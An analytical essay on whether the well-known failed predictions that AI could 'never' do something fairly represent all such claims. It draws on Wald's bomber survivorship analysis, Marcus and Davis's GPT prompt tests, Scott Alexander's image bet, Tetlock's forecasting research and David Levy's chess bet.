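# Selection effects in the remembered record of failed claims about AI's limits

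## Limit claims about AI and the record of those that failed

For as long as there have been computers, people have confidently named tasks that computers would never do, and computers have gone on to do some of them. People often argue from this record that the next such claim will probably turn out wrong too. Some base the argument on their own mistakes. In *AI Is Doing Everything We Said It Never Would*, the marketing commentator Penn (2026) looks back at tasks he had filed under "never" for artificial intelligence (AI) only six years earlier. They include emulating relationships and understanding life experience, and he reports that millions of people now use AI for such things.

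The argument is an induction from past cases to a new one. Its strength depends on whether the cases people remember are representative of all past cases, including the forgotten ones. Checking this requires defining some terms.

### What counts as a limit claim

A limit claim is a statement that AI, or a kind of AI, cannot do some task, either ever or before a stated date. The strongest form is that no machine will ever do the task, however people build it. One working system is enough to disprove a claim of this form, though no amount of waiting can prove it.

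Other critics claim only that a particular method will fail. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport reports that the AI skeptic Gary Marcus told him large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never deliver the automated workers that people had been told to expect in 2025. Marcus's claim would still hold if a machine of a quite different design did the work. Anyone judging the claim would have to decide which promises he meant, and whether a language model with other software attached still counts as the same technology.

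A limit claim can also include a date. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1960 paper that reports an estimate by an Air Force study group. The group thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. He also quotes a 1966 advisory report on machine translation of general scientific text, which concluded that "none is in immediate prospect". This claim gives no date, but the word "immediate" limits it to the near future, and it would be much bolder without that word.

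A limit claim is refuted when a system does what the claim ruled out in its original wording and scope. Suppose a columnist wrote in 2005 that no computer would ever compose a limerick good enough for a certain magazine to print. If the magazine printed a computer's limerick in 2020, that would refute the claim. But if the columnist had added "without help from a human editor", and an editor had fixed the last line, the printed limerick would not refute the claim.

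A limit claim is open when it is clear enough to test and no system has refuted it. "No robot will win a sheepdog trial before 2060" is open. A claim is unscorable when it is too vague or hedged for any result to count clearly against it, as with "computers will probably never appreciate a sunset the way we do".

Real claims are often harder to sort than these invented ones. Penn argues that AI must understand human life experience in general, because otherwise people would not use it for therapy and companionship. Heavy use is some evidence, but whether it refutes his earlier claim that AI would never understand it depends on what he meant by "understand" at the time. He sets aside whether AI is capable of the tasks and points to what people do with it. On a strict reading, some of his refuted claims may be unscorable.

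### How the remembered record comes about

The remembered record is the set of limit claims that people still quote in articles, talks, books and lists. In arguments about AI, people often add remarks about other technologies to this record. In the newsletter *Why AI Will Fail*, for example, Ruben cites Steve Ballmer of Microsoft giving the iPhone no chance of a significant market share, Larry Ellison of Oracle calling cloud computing insane, and the economist Paul Krugman comparing the internet's economic impact to that of the fax machine.

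In Scientific American's *Use It Better*, the technology columnist David Pogue gives one such list, of what he calls the worst tech predictions of all time. He opens by saying that forecasters end up looking foolish, especially when they predict that "something won't happen or isn't possible". His list only partly supports this, because it also includes optimistic predictions by Bill Gates, who expected great things of the operating system OS/2 in 1987 and promised in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years.

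A list of twenty failed predictions from the business news site Quartz is just as mixed, and most of its entries are not limit claims. In ten, someone doubted or underrated a technology. In seven, someone promised too much (electricity too cheap to meter, jetpacks, flying cars). The other three, such as a record executive's rejection of the Beatles, fit neither group. Most of the ten doubters were talking about markets and habits. The clearest claim about what a machine could not do is Lord Kelvin's statement in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible.

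How compilers gather their entries matters more than the mix. The editors at Quartz say they chose predictions for what they reveal about "the specific cognitive patterns that make intelligent people confidently ...", which rules out any prediction that came true. The best-known compendium, *The Experts Speak*, began when the magazine editor Victor Navasky set up an "Institute of Expertology" and asked readers to mail in examples of failed expertise, according to Nader in *Navasky's Satire*. Penguin Random House advertises a couple of thousand examples on its page for the book. The appeal did not ask for experts who had been right, and none of these compilers counts the claims left out, so the total doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

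The same method yields the opposite lesson when compilers look for forecasts that promised too much. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous hobby site, collects such forecasts and marks each one falsified or open, so it has no category for those that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed forecasts, of which only two were too pessimistic, one of them the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's on chess. The table includes only claims whose deadline had passed, which largely excludes claims that AI will "never" do something, and its compilers concede that it does not hold every statement anyone made. Muehlhauser had already encountered the inference people draw from such material, that AI has a history of hype and so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Readers of these lists learn to distrust people who say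 "soon", while readers of lists of failed limit claims learn to distrust people who say "never". Both lessons could be right, since forecasters can err in both directions, but neither kind of list shows how often such claims fail.

An entry can also stay in circulation without being accurate. Pogue prints the line attributed to Gates that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, but admits there is no evidence Gates said it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists a 1970 forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years under the name of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, although Muehlhauser documents that Minsky denied making it.

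Some writers state how they chose their cases. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu scores a single critic and explains that he picked the most widely cited AI skeptic he had seen. He is honest about this rule, but it is still selection by fame. Luu's own position on AI doesn't depend on the historical record. He writes that if something is already happening, the people who call it impossible are probably wrong. This thesis is much weaker than the argument from famous failures because it covers only claims that events have already contradicted.

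### Wald's aircraft

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the chance of seeing a case depends on the thing being measured. The usual illustration is a story about the mathematician Abraham Wald, who did calculations for the American military in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers showed Wald where returning bombers had the most bullet holes and proposed to put armour there. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

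Wald's memoranda on the subject, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted long after his death, contain the reasoning in a much drier form. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an invented mission in which 400 planes go out and 359 return, with 202 hits among them. He starts with q, the probability that a plane survives a single hit, and assumes that earlier hits do not weaken it. Of the planes hit j times, then, only a share q^j returns. Let a_j be the share of all planes sent out that came back with j hits. Dividing a_j by q^j gives the share that took j hits in the first place, and these shares must add up to the share of planes that took any hits at all:

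Σ a_j / q^j = 1 − a_0 (summing over j = 1, 2, 3, …)

Here a_0 is the share that came back untouched. For the invented mission the equation gives q = 0.85. Wald then turns to single parts of the plane:

q(i) = (δ(i) / γ(i)) × q

In this formula, q(i) is the chance of surviving a hit on part i, δ(i) is that part's share of the hits found on returning planes, and γ(i) is the chance that a hit lands there, which Wald takes from the part's share of the plane's area. The engines make up 26.9% of the area but show only 19.3% of the hits, because the planes that didn't return are missing from the count. The formula gives 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85 = 0.61, so a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time. The fuselage has a larger share of the hits than of the area, and a hit there brings the plane down only 5% of the time.

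Wald is explicit that the returning planes are not enough evidence on their own. If every hole on them is in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. To tell these cases apart, he also needed to know how many planes had set out and where bullets tend to land, which one can learn from the spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds "very little evidence for the best bits" of the popular version and says that Wald gives no advice on what the military should do. That is nearly right, though Wald does remark in his last worked example that such results "can be used as guides for locating protective armor". Casselman softened his verdict in a postscript after a colleague pointed him to a 1980 note by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians*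 (2020) quotes Wallis recalling that the military "was inclined to provide protection for those parts" that showed the most hits on returning planes. The evidence for the officers' mistake is therefore one participant's memory from almost four decades later, while Wald's correction is documented in his own writing. According to the publisher's summary of Wald, analysts later applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

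The dramatic parts have no such support. In a retelling in Outlook India, the Royal Air Force added armour on Wald's advice and its losses fell. The article also reports as Wald's finding that a cannon shell in the engine was the deadliest kind of hit, but he derived that result from data he labelled hypothetical. The familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots is also recent. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traced it to the web designer Cameron Moll, who made up the dots around 2005.

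Wald's problem is a case of survivorship, the selection effect in which people see only the cases that passed some filter. For bombers the filter was enemy fire, and only the planes that returned could be examined. For limit claims the filter is memory, which seems to work the other way round, preserving the claims that failed. When a machine does something that was supposed to be impossible, people have a reason to dig up the old quotation, but they have no such reason to recall a claim that nothing has contradicted, so it is forgotten along with most other forecasts. Cato Unbound (2011) makes the general point about *The Economist*'s annual issue on the year ahead, which people read avidly and then forget.

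A second difference makes the present case harder. Wald knew that 400 planes had taken off. Nobody knows how many limit claims people have made about AI, or how many times more likely a refuted claim is to be remembered than an unrefuted one (the retention ratio), so nobody can infer the missing claims from the remembered ones as he did with planes.

### The refutation rate

The dispute is over the refutation rate, the share of a set of limit claims that has been refuted by a given date. The rate means little unless both the set and the date are stated. Suppose there were 200 testable limit claims from a single decade, and AI systems had refuted 60 of them by 2026, a rate of 30%. If people still quote 30 of the 200, and 27 of those 30 have been refuted, the rate for the quoted claims is 90%. Both figures are correct, but someone who knows only the quoted claims will naturally give the higher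 one.

The date matters because a refuted claim stays refuted, so the rate for a fixed set of claims can rise over the years but cannot fall. If only 20 of the 200 imaginary claims had been refuted by 2016, the rate then was 10%. The rate also depends on how unscorable claims are treated. Including 50 of them in the set lowers the 2026 rate from 30% to 24%, with no change in what machines can do.

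Disagreements about what the famous failures prove are mostly about the limit claims that nobody quotes. One view is that the remembered record is a fair guide, because limit claims in general fail about as often as the famous ones did. Another is that the record overstates how often limit claims fail, because refuted claims make good anecdotes while open ones are forgotten. A third is that the record understates it, because AI systems disprove many limit claims without anyone noting that the claims were wrong.

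## The view that the record is a fair guide: limit claims usually fail

People who treat the remembered record as a fair guide argue that those who announce limits keep making the same mistake, and that critics of present-day AI are making it again. They seldom argue from the rate at which limit claims have failed.

### Turing's diagnosis and Clarke's law

The mathematician Alan Turing described the mistake in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when only a handful of electronic computers existed. He answers a family of objections to thinking machines that he calls "arguments from various disabilities". The objector concedes everything machines have done so far but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and using words properly. He says people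 seldom support these claims, and he believes the claims are "mostly founded on the principle of scientific induction". Someone who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and useless outside one narrow job, concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing attributes many of these limits to small storage capacity, which engineers could increase.

His reply explains why people make limit claims, but he does not count how many fail, and in 1950 there was little to count. Some of his examples, such as enjoying strawberries and cream, still cannot be scored.

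The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned a similar observation into a rule in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. Under the rule, now known as Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. Clarke based it on cases from the history of science and engineering. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. The philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, but within a few decades astronomers began to work it out from starlight. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power, and physicists started the first chain reaction five years after his death.

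Newcomb's word "known" fits Turing's diagnosis well, since Newcomb was reasoning from the machinery of his day. But none of these cases involves AI, and Clarke found them by looking for failed prophecies. That search would miss claims that have held up so far, such as the claim by distinguished physicists that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, apply the idea to AI. They write that many things AI does today would have been considered impossible a generation ago, and that confidence in impossibility is therefore a simple mistake. Their claim is about what people might have answered if asked, which is hard to check. They also warn that history is an unreliable basis for predicting the future of AI, though they direct this warning at skeptics.

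### Marcus's prompts and the models that came after

The series of events that holders of this view now cite most began in January 2020. For *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (2020) gave unfinished sentences to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, and recorded its continuations. GPT-2 gave a total of five for two trophies plus another, and 24 for four plates with one cookie on each. It correctly completed a sentence about a person from Athens with Greek as the language they spoke, but it gave fluent Creole for a person from Mykonos, and it got only one of five such lesser-known places right. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the idea that a system can acquire intelligence from data alone, with almost nothing built in. He wrote that "so far it has failed" and that it was time to consider other approaches.

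GPT-3 followed within months. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a forum post from 2020, reports that the new model handled the old examples well. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published six new failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which a person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

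Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, ran both sets on an improved version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, he counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strictly he graded, and he counted four and a half out of six for the later set. He summarized the lesson in a heading, "If You Don't Like An AI's Performance, Wait A Year Or Two". He also stressed that Marcus might still be right that these models lack some essential kind of intelligence, and he thought none of the examples bore on that question. The series ended with *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), in which GPT-4 answered all fifteen prompts correctly.

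In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, the critics Davis and Marcus (2022) reran their whole set of about 80 prompts on the newer GPT-3. The success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50%, but some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, the model's answer changed from seven, which is correct, to five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander could not have noticed this because he had retested only failures.

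Their own set also has problems. When they first published it, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), they explained that they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had discarded, without keeping a record, those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered reasonably. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the set to measure progress, but two years later they used it that way themselves.

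The full list still helps show how the six published failures came about. Davis and Marcus had run most prompts twice, at different settings for randomness. On two of the six, about moving a dinner table and stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the 2020 model had failed at one setting and succeeded at the other. Both are among the four that Alexander counted as clearly corrected, so half of his clear successes in that round were things the 2020 model could already do.

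GPT-4's perfect score is harder to attribute to luck, but the prompts had been public for years by then. Marcus and Davis warn in *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published in Communications of the ACM, that published examples often end up in training data. Readers of the GPT-4 post argued about this. One had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that the model did just as well. Another noted that the web pages with the prompts reproduce the wrong answers, so a model that copied them would repeat the errors.

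Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, conceded that later models had fixed some of his examples, but held that the general problems remained in areas such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. That figure is fairly modest, given that he thought later models had fixed every example so far within two years.

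### The image bet

*My Bet* is named after a bet about AI-generated images. In 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw the objects in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. Alexander expected such problems to go away after "a few months of future research". A commenter, Vitor, replied that truly solving this "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building a human-level AI, and offered to bet.

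In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander gives the terms of the bet, which he had drafted. On June 1, 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten images for each. One prompt asked for a llama with a bell on its tail and a child on its back, and another for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

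Alexander (2022), in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, declared victory that September with images from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff grade the images, and he withdrew the claim. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) then put the question to forecasters, who gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's grader during 2023, but none did.

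| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied, of 5 | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best then available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Even with such specific prompts, graders disagreed. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a forum post, credits Imagen 3 with four of them. The final result was not close, though, and Alexander generalised from it. He wrote that whenever critics have said a task requires real understanding and so will always be beyond AI, better pattern-matching has been enough to do it. This is the strongest form of the fair-guide view. In the same post he admits that ChatGPT-4o could not quite manage a longer prompt with a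 fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered the skill. He had thought the bet was stupid because a company can train a model to handle any known set of prompts. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

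Davis reran an old list in full. It had 17 prompts from 2022, mostly about the parts of things, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge, and the model had three tries at each, with feedback in between. *Don't Ride This Bike!* (Marcus and Davis, 2024) reports that ChatGPT failed 13 of them in November 2024. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) gives the November figure as 11 and reports that it had fallen to 4 by July 2025. This is better evidence for the view than the bet is, because a critic wrote the prompts, kept all of them and graded the results himself, although these prompts too had been online since 2022.

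Image models took longer to pass another test, drawing a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus reports in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed it four times out of four in June 2025. Willison (2026) reproduces a picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 made in April 2026 of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican. Keleher reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that the same model still could not remove the correct leg from a spider.

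Marcus's other lists set much larger tasks. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that by the end of 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks, which include following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. A later bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage runs to the end of 2027 and covers ten tasks, including writing books of Pulitzer quality. Brundage wins if AI manages at least eight. Forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance that AI will achieve more than two of the original five tasks before 2030 at 97%. They may well be right, but the outcome of the trophy and cookie examples is weak evidence about whether AI will be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

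### Why selection might matter little here

A defender of this view can accept that most forgotten limit claims are lost for good and still argue that the loss does little to weaken it. Marcus and Davis picked their own tests, as the clearest cases they could find, and published them before anyone knew which ones later models would pass. The refuted claims also cover tasks with little in common, from counting cookies to drawing llamas, and one could add the famous mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026. A single habit, extrapolating from current systems, accounts for all of them. If new limit claims come from the same habit, they should fail for the same reason, whatever happened to the forgotten ones.

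The point about critics choosing their own tests applies only to the few critics who published tests. Davis, in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, links to more than a dozen reports of such tests from 2016 to 2025, which is unusual. Someone who writes in a newspaper column that AI will never run a school gives no test to rerun. Published prompts are also short, and anyone can check them in a minute. Their makers looked for tasks that the current model failed, many of them only slightly too hard for it, so one would expect later models to pass such tests early. The image bet does not fit the argument, because Alexander wrote the prompts and Vitor only accepted them.

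A failed prompt is also different from a limit claim. Marcus showed that GPT-2 could not add up trophies, and that is still true of GPT-2. His broader claim is that large language models on their own are inherently weak at understanding the world. GPT-4's fifteen correct answers are evidence against that claim, but they do not refute it the way a working aeroplane refutes the claim that nobody will fly.

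The variety of the tasks would matter more if the refutations were independent of one another. Most of these were not. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, argues that GPT-3 gained its new abilities over GPT-2 from sheer size, and Alexander's own case rests on the same trend. When one larger model passes fifteen prompts, it is closer to one event than to fifteen. Statisticians have a standard correction for cases that rise and fall together:

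n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, ρ is the average correlation between their outcomes, and n_eff is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. With fifteen prompts and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 15 / 8, or slightly less than two. Clarke's examples are more nearly independent, since aircraft, starlight and atomic energy have little to do with each other, but he picked those limit claims because they had failed.

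The more completely one cause explains the refutations, the fewer independent refutations the defender can cite. A common cause can still support a prediction if it keeps operating. But the argument from past failures then becomes a forecast that models will keep improving as they have, and that forecast needs evidence about the models themselves. Alexander seems to have understood this in 2022, when he put himself "close to 50-50" on whether bigger versions of the same kind of system would develop full reasoning.

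Not every limit claim is an extrapolation from current systems. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and a larger computer won't change that. Marcus argues from a theory that predicting words is different from modelling what happens in the world. The theory may be wrong, but it is more than a generalisation from the machines he has seen. Even a claim that does rest on a hasty generalisation can turn out to be true.

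Turing's warning about induction also applies to his successors. He thought human works and customs were poor material for induction unless one had examined a very large part of space and time, and he compared the careless reasoner to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. A person who knows only the famous failures has a similarly narrow sample. Alexander is open about this, calling himself "a dumb pattern-matcher" who hopes that the future will resemble the past.

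### Forecasts of success that failed

The same style of argument also works against confident forecasts of success, which have often failed too, from Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years to the missed deadlines in Keenable's table. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes a case in which a skeptic did better than the car industry. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer wrote that cars that could drive without human supervision under set conditions would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, although several large car makers said they would be. He counts this as a success. A strict scorer might object that Waymo was already selling driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020. Allyn-Feuer also says that other predictions of his failed, but he does not list them, so his record is a selection too.

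Missed deadlines count against the fair-guide view. If a forecast that AI would do something by a given year failed, then the claim that AI would not do it by then was correct, even if nobody made that claim. Missed deadlines do not give the same support to claims that AI will never do something. Simon was wrong to predict in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but anyone who had replied that no computer would ever beat the champion would have been proved wrong in 1997.

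The image bet went the same way on a smaller scale. Alexander expected the problem to disappear within months, the Metaculus forecasters expected a winner in 2023, and Vitor doubted that anything short of human-level AI would pass the test. A claim made in June 2022 that no generator would pass by the end of 2023 would have held, but the same claim for the end of 2025 would have failed.

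## The view that the record overstates failure: which claims become anecdotes

People have little reason to repeat a limit claim that held, such as one from 2022 that no image generator would pass Alexander's test before 2024. The view that the remembered record overstates failure starts from such cases. Its supporters can accept that the famous limit claims failed, but they argue that refuted claims more easily pass the several filters that determine which claims people still quote decades later.

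To become an anecdote, a claim usually has to be specific enough to check and short enough to quote. It helps if readers have heard of the person who made it. Then something has to happen that sends writers looking for it. Filters like these raise the refutation rate among remembered claims only if refuted claims get through more often than others. If people remembered only the claims that critics made on Tuesdays, for example, they would forget most claims, but the rate would stay about the same.

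### Claims that someone can check

Many statements about the limits of AI never become anecdotes because nobody can say what would count against them. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) suggests that such vagueness is "an essential survival skill" for pundits, who work in a world full of surprises and want to keep the trust of people who share their beliefs. Big Think, introducing a video of Tetlock, says that famous pundits almost never make forecasts anyone could prove false.

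Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, asked workshop participants to put a number on "fair chance", the phrase an adviser used before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. A critic who wrote that there was a fair chance AI would never run a law firm could therefore still defend the forecast after such a firm opened, by saying he had meant 15%.

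Leaving unscorable claims out of the count raises the refutation rate. Whether this is a distortion depends on whether one thinks such claims belonged in the count. The share of real claims about AI's limits that are unscorable is unknown. The exercise tested only one phrase, which was not about AI.

### Wording that travels

The best evidence on quotable wording comes from films. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) took the scripts of about 1,000 films and paired each sentence that Internet Movie Database users had listed as memorable with one they had not. Both sentences had the same number of words, and the same character spoke them at nearly the same point in the film. The main difference within each of the roughly 2,200 pairs was therefore the choice of words.

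The memorable lines used less common words. In about 60% of the pairs, a statistical model of newspaper language found the memorable line less predictable than its partner, although its grammar was just as ordinary. Memorable lines were also easier to use outside their scene. Third-person pronouns such as "he" and "they" usually refer back to something said earlier, and the memorable line had fewer of them in 64% of the pairs that differed in their use. Memorable lines also tended to have fewer past-tense verbs and to use "a" more often.

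Six people who had not seen the films picked out the memorable line 78% of the time on average, and about 11,300 people who later took an online version averaged 72%. A program that used the measured features was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So wording matters, but these features account for only part of its effect.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues matched the lines for length because they expected short ones to be easier to remember, so their study doesn't test whether shortness helps. It also doesn't test whether the speaker's fame helps, since both lines in a pair have the same speaker. They found that 431 advertising slogans resembled the memorable lines more than the forgotten ones, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to films. No similar study has yet been done of claims about AI's limits.

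Even if they follow the same pattern, it isn't obvious that quotable claims fail more often. They might, because qualifications make a sentence harder to reuse but also harder to refute. Compare two invented claims, "No machine will ever translate a poem" and "The methods now in use will not, without an editor, produce translations of poems that a good publisher would accept." The first is much easier to quote, but it rules out far more, so more kinds of system could refute it. If writers prefer sentences like the first, they are choosing the claims most exposed to refutation. This is plausible, but the film study didn't examine whether lines were true.

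### Well-known authors

The evidence on fame comes mostly from Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts. It covered some 280 experts and 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound. *Expert Political Judgment* explains that on a typical question, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing.

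In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one grand theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify what they say. The hedgehogs made more mistakes but got more hits on Google. Among those who exaggerated most, optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a review by Louis Menand, who says that the better known forecasters are, the less reliable their forecasts are likely to be.

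The underlying link between experts' style of reasoning and the attention they receive is more modest. In a passage from his book that *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces, Tetlock reports that experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so style goes with roughly 8% of the variation in attention. The 0.37 figure is also for overconfidence, which is not quite the same as being wrong. Tetlock adds that the cause probably runs both ways, since overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention.

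The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2005, objected that Tetlock's study has its own selection effect, because it left out questions that experts would have thought too easy to be worth asking. Experts presumably do well on those. The record of limit claims has the same problem. Someone in 1968 could safely have said that no computer would write a good novel by 1970, but few people bother to make a claim that nobody disputes, and fewer would print it. Some of the most reliable limit claims may therefore be missing from the record because no one made them.

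Tetlock's result is hard to apply to AI because the exaggerators in his study predicted dramatic change, whereas a limit claim predicts that something will stay as it is. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he imagines a television producer choosing an expert who is sure of a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who expects no great change. By that reasoning, most limit claims should be too dull to broadcast, though "AI will never do this" is also the kind of sweeping statement that Tetlock thinks producers like. No one has measured whether famous critics of AI are wrong more often than obscure ones. If they are equally accurate, the preference for famous names makes the record smaller but doesn't bias it.

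### An event that sends writers looking

Even a short, clear claim by a famous person that AI will never do some task can go unread for decades, until a machine does the task and writers go looking for the claim. If the claim is true, writers never have that reason to look for it. This filter inherently favours refuted claims, and the case for overstatement depends on it more than on the other filters.

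What kind of event is possible depends on the form of the claim:

| Claim | What would show it wrong | What would show it right |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do X by a given year | The year ends and no system has done X | A system does X in time |
| AI will not do X by a given year | A system does X in time | The year ends and no system has done X |
| AI will do X some day | Nothing | A system does X |
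| AI will never do X | A system does X | Nothing |

A claim that AI will not do something by a certain date can therefore draw attention when that date arrives, even if the claim holds. Usually nobody notices the deadline pass unless money depends on the outcome.

### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the chess champion of Scotland, went to a party in Edinburgh during a conference on AI. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how he beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a friendly game there. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year at the time. McCarthy took half the bet and their host, Donald Michie, the other half. Two more researchers joined later for £250 each.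 One of them, Seymour Papert, was so confident that he wanted to bet on five years, but Levy told him that would be unfair to Papert. Michie then doubled his own share, which brought the total to £1,250.

Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion. He knew the program could search only a few moves ahead, so he made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear much later. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, and he lost the fourth after trying a risky opening to see what would happen. He won the match 3½–1½. In a column for The Spectator (1978), he admitted that it had been far harder than he "had dreamed possible" when he made the bet. McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter saying he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and the progress had come from programs that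 just examined enormous numbers of positions.

Levy's bet was a limit claim that held, and people still retell it. The Computer History Museum has a page about it, *Levy's Bet*, and ChessBase's *Computer chess history* also tells the story, although in that version the researchers had predicted a win over the world champion. But the bet had advantages that few limit claims have, including a deadline, a large sum of money and a public match for which an exhibition paid both sides. Levy also wrote about it often, and he says the publicity was very good for his career.

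He made other claims about computer chess that fewer people know:

| Year | Levy's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No program will beat him in a match within ten years | Held |
| 1973 | He would still win if the bet ran for another ten years | Held: he first lost a match in 1989 |
| 1973 | No program will become an International Master before 2000, and an electronic world champion is science fiction | Wrong in substance: Deep Thought beat Levy, an International Master, 4–0 in 1989, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
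| 1974 | The programmers of CHAOS will not, within a year, make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly | Held |
| 1977 | A similar claim about the same ending, against the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov | Refuted about a year later |
| 1979 | No program will beat him in a match within five years | Held |

Four of the six held, and all four had deadlines of a year to fifteen years. This is not a fair sample of Levy's opinions, since most of these claims survive because someone had bet money or a case of whisky on them. Still, anyone who knew only the third row would get the wrong idea of his judgement. Afflictor's blog post *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* gives only that row. It quotes his remarks about the International Master title and the world champion and calls them confident, although Levy had written that he was "tempted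 to speculate". It omits his confident and correct statement, from the same passage, that he would win the bet and could safely extend it by ten years.

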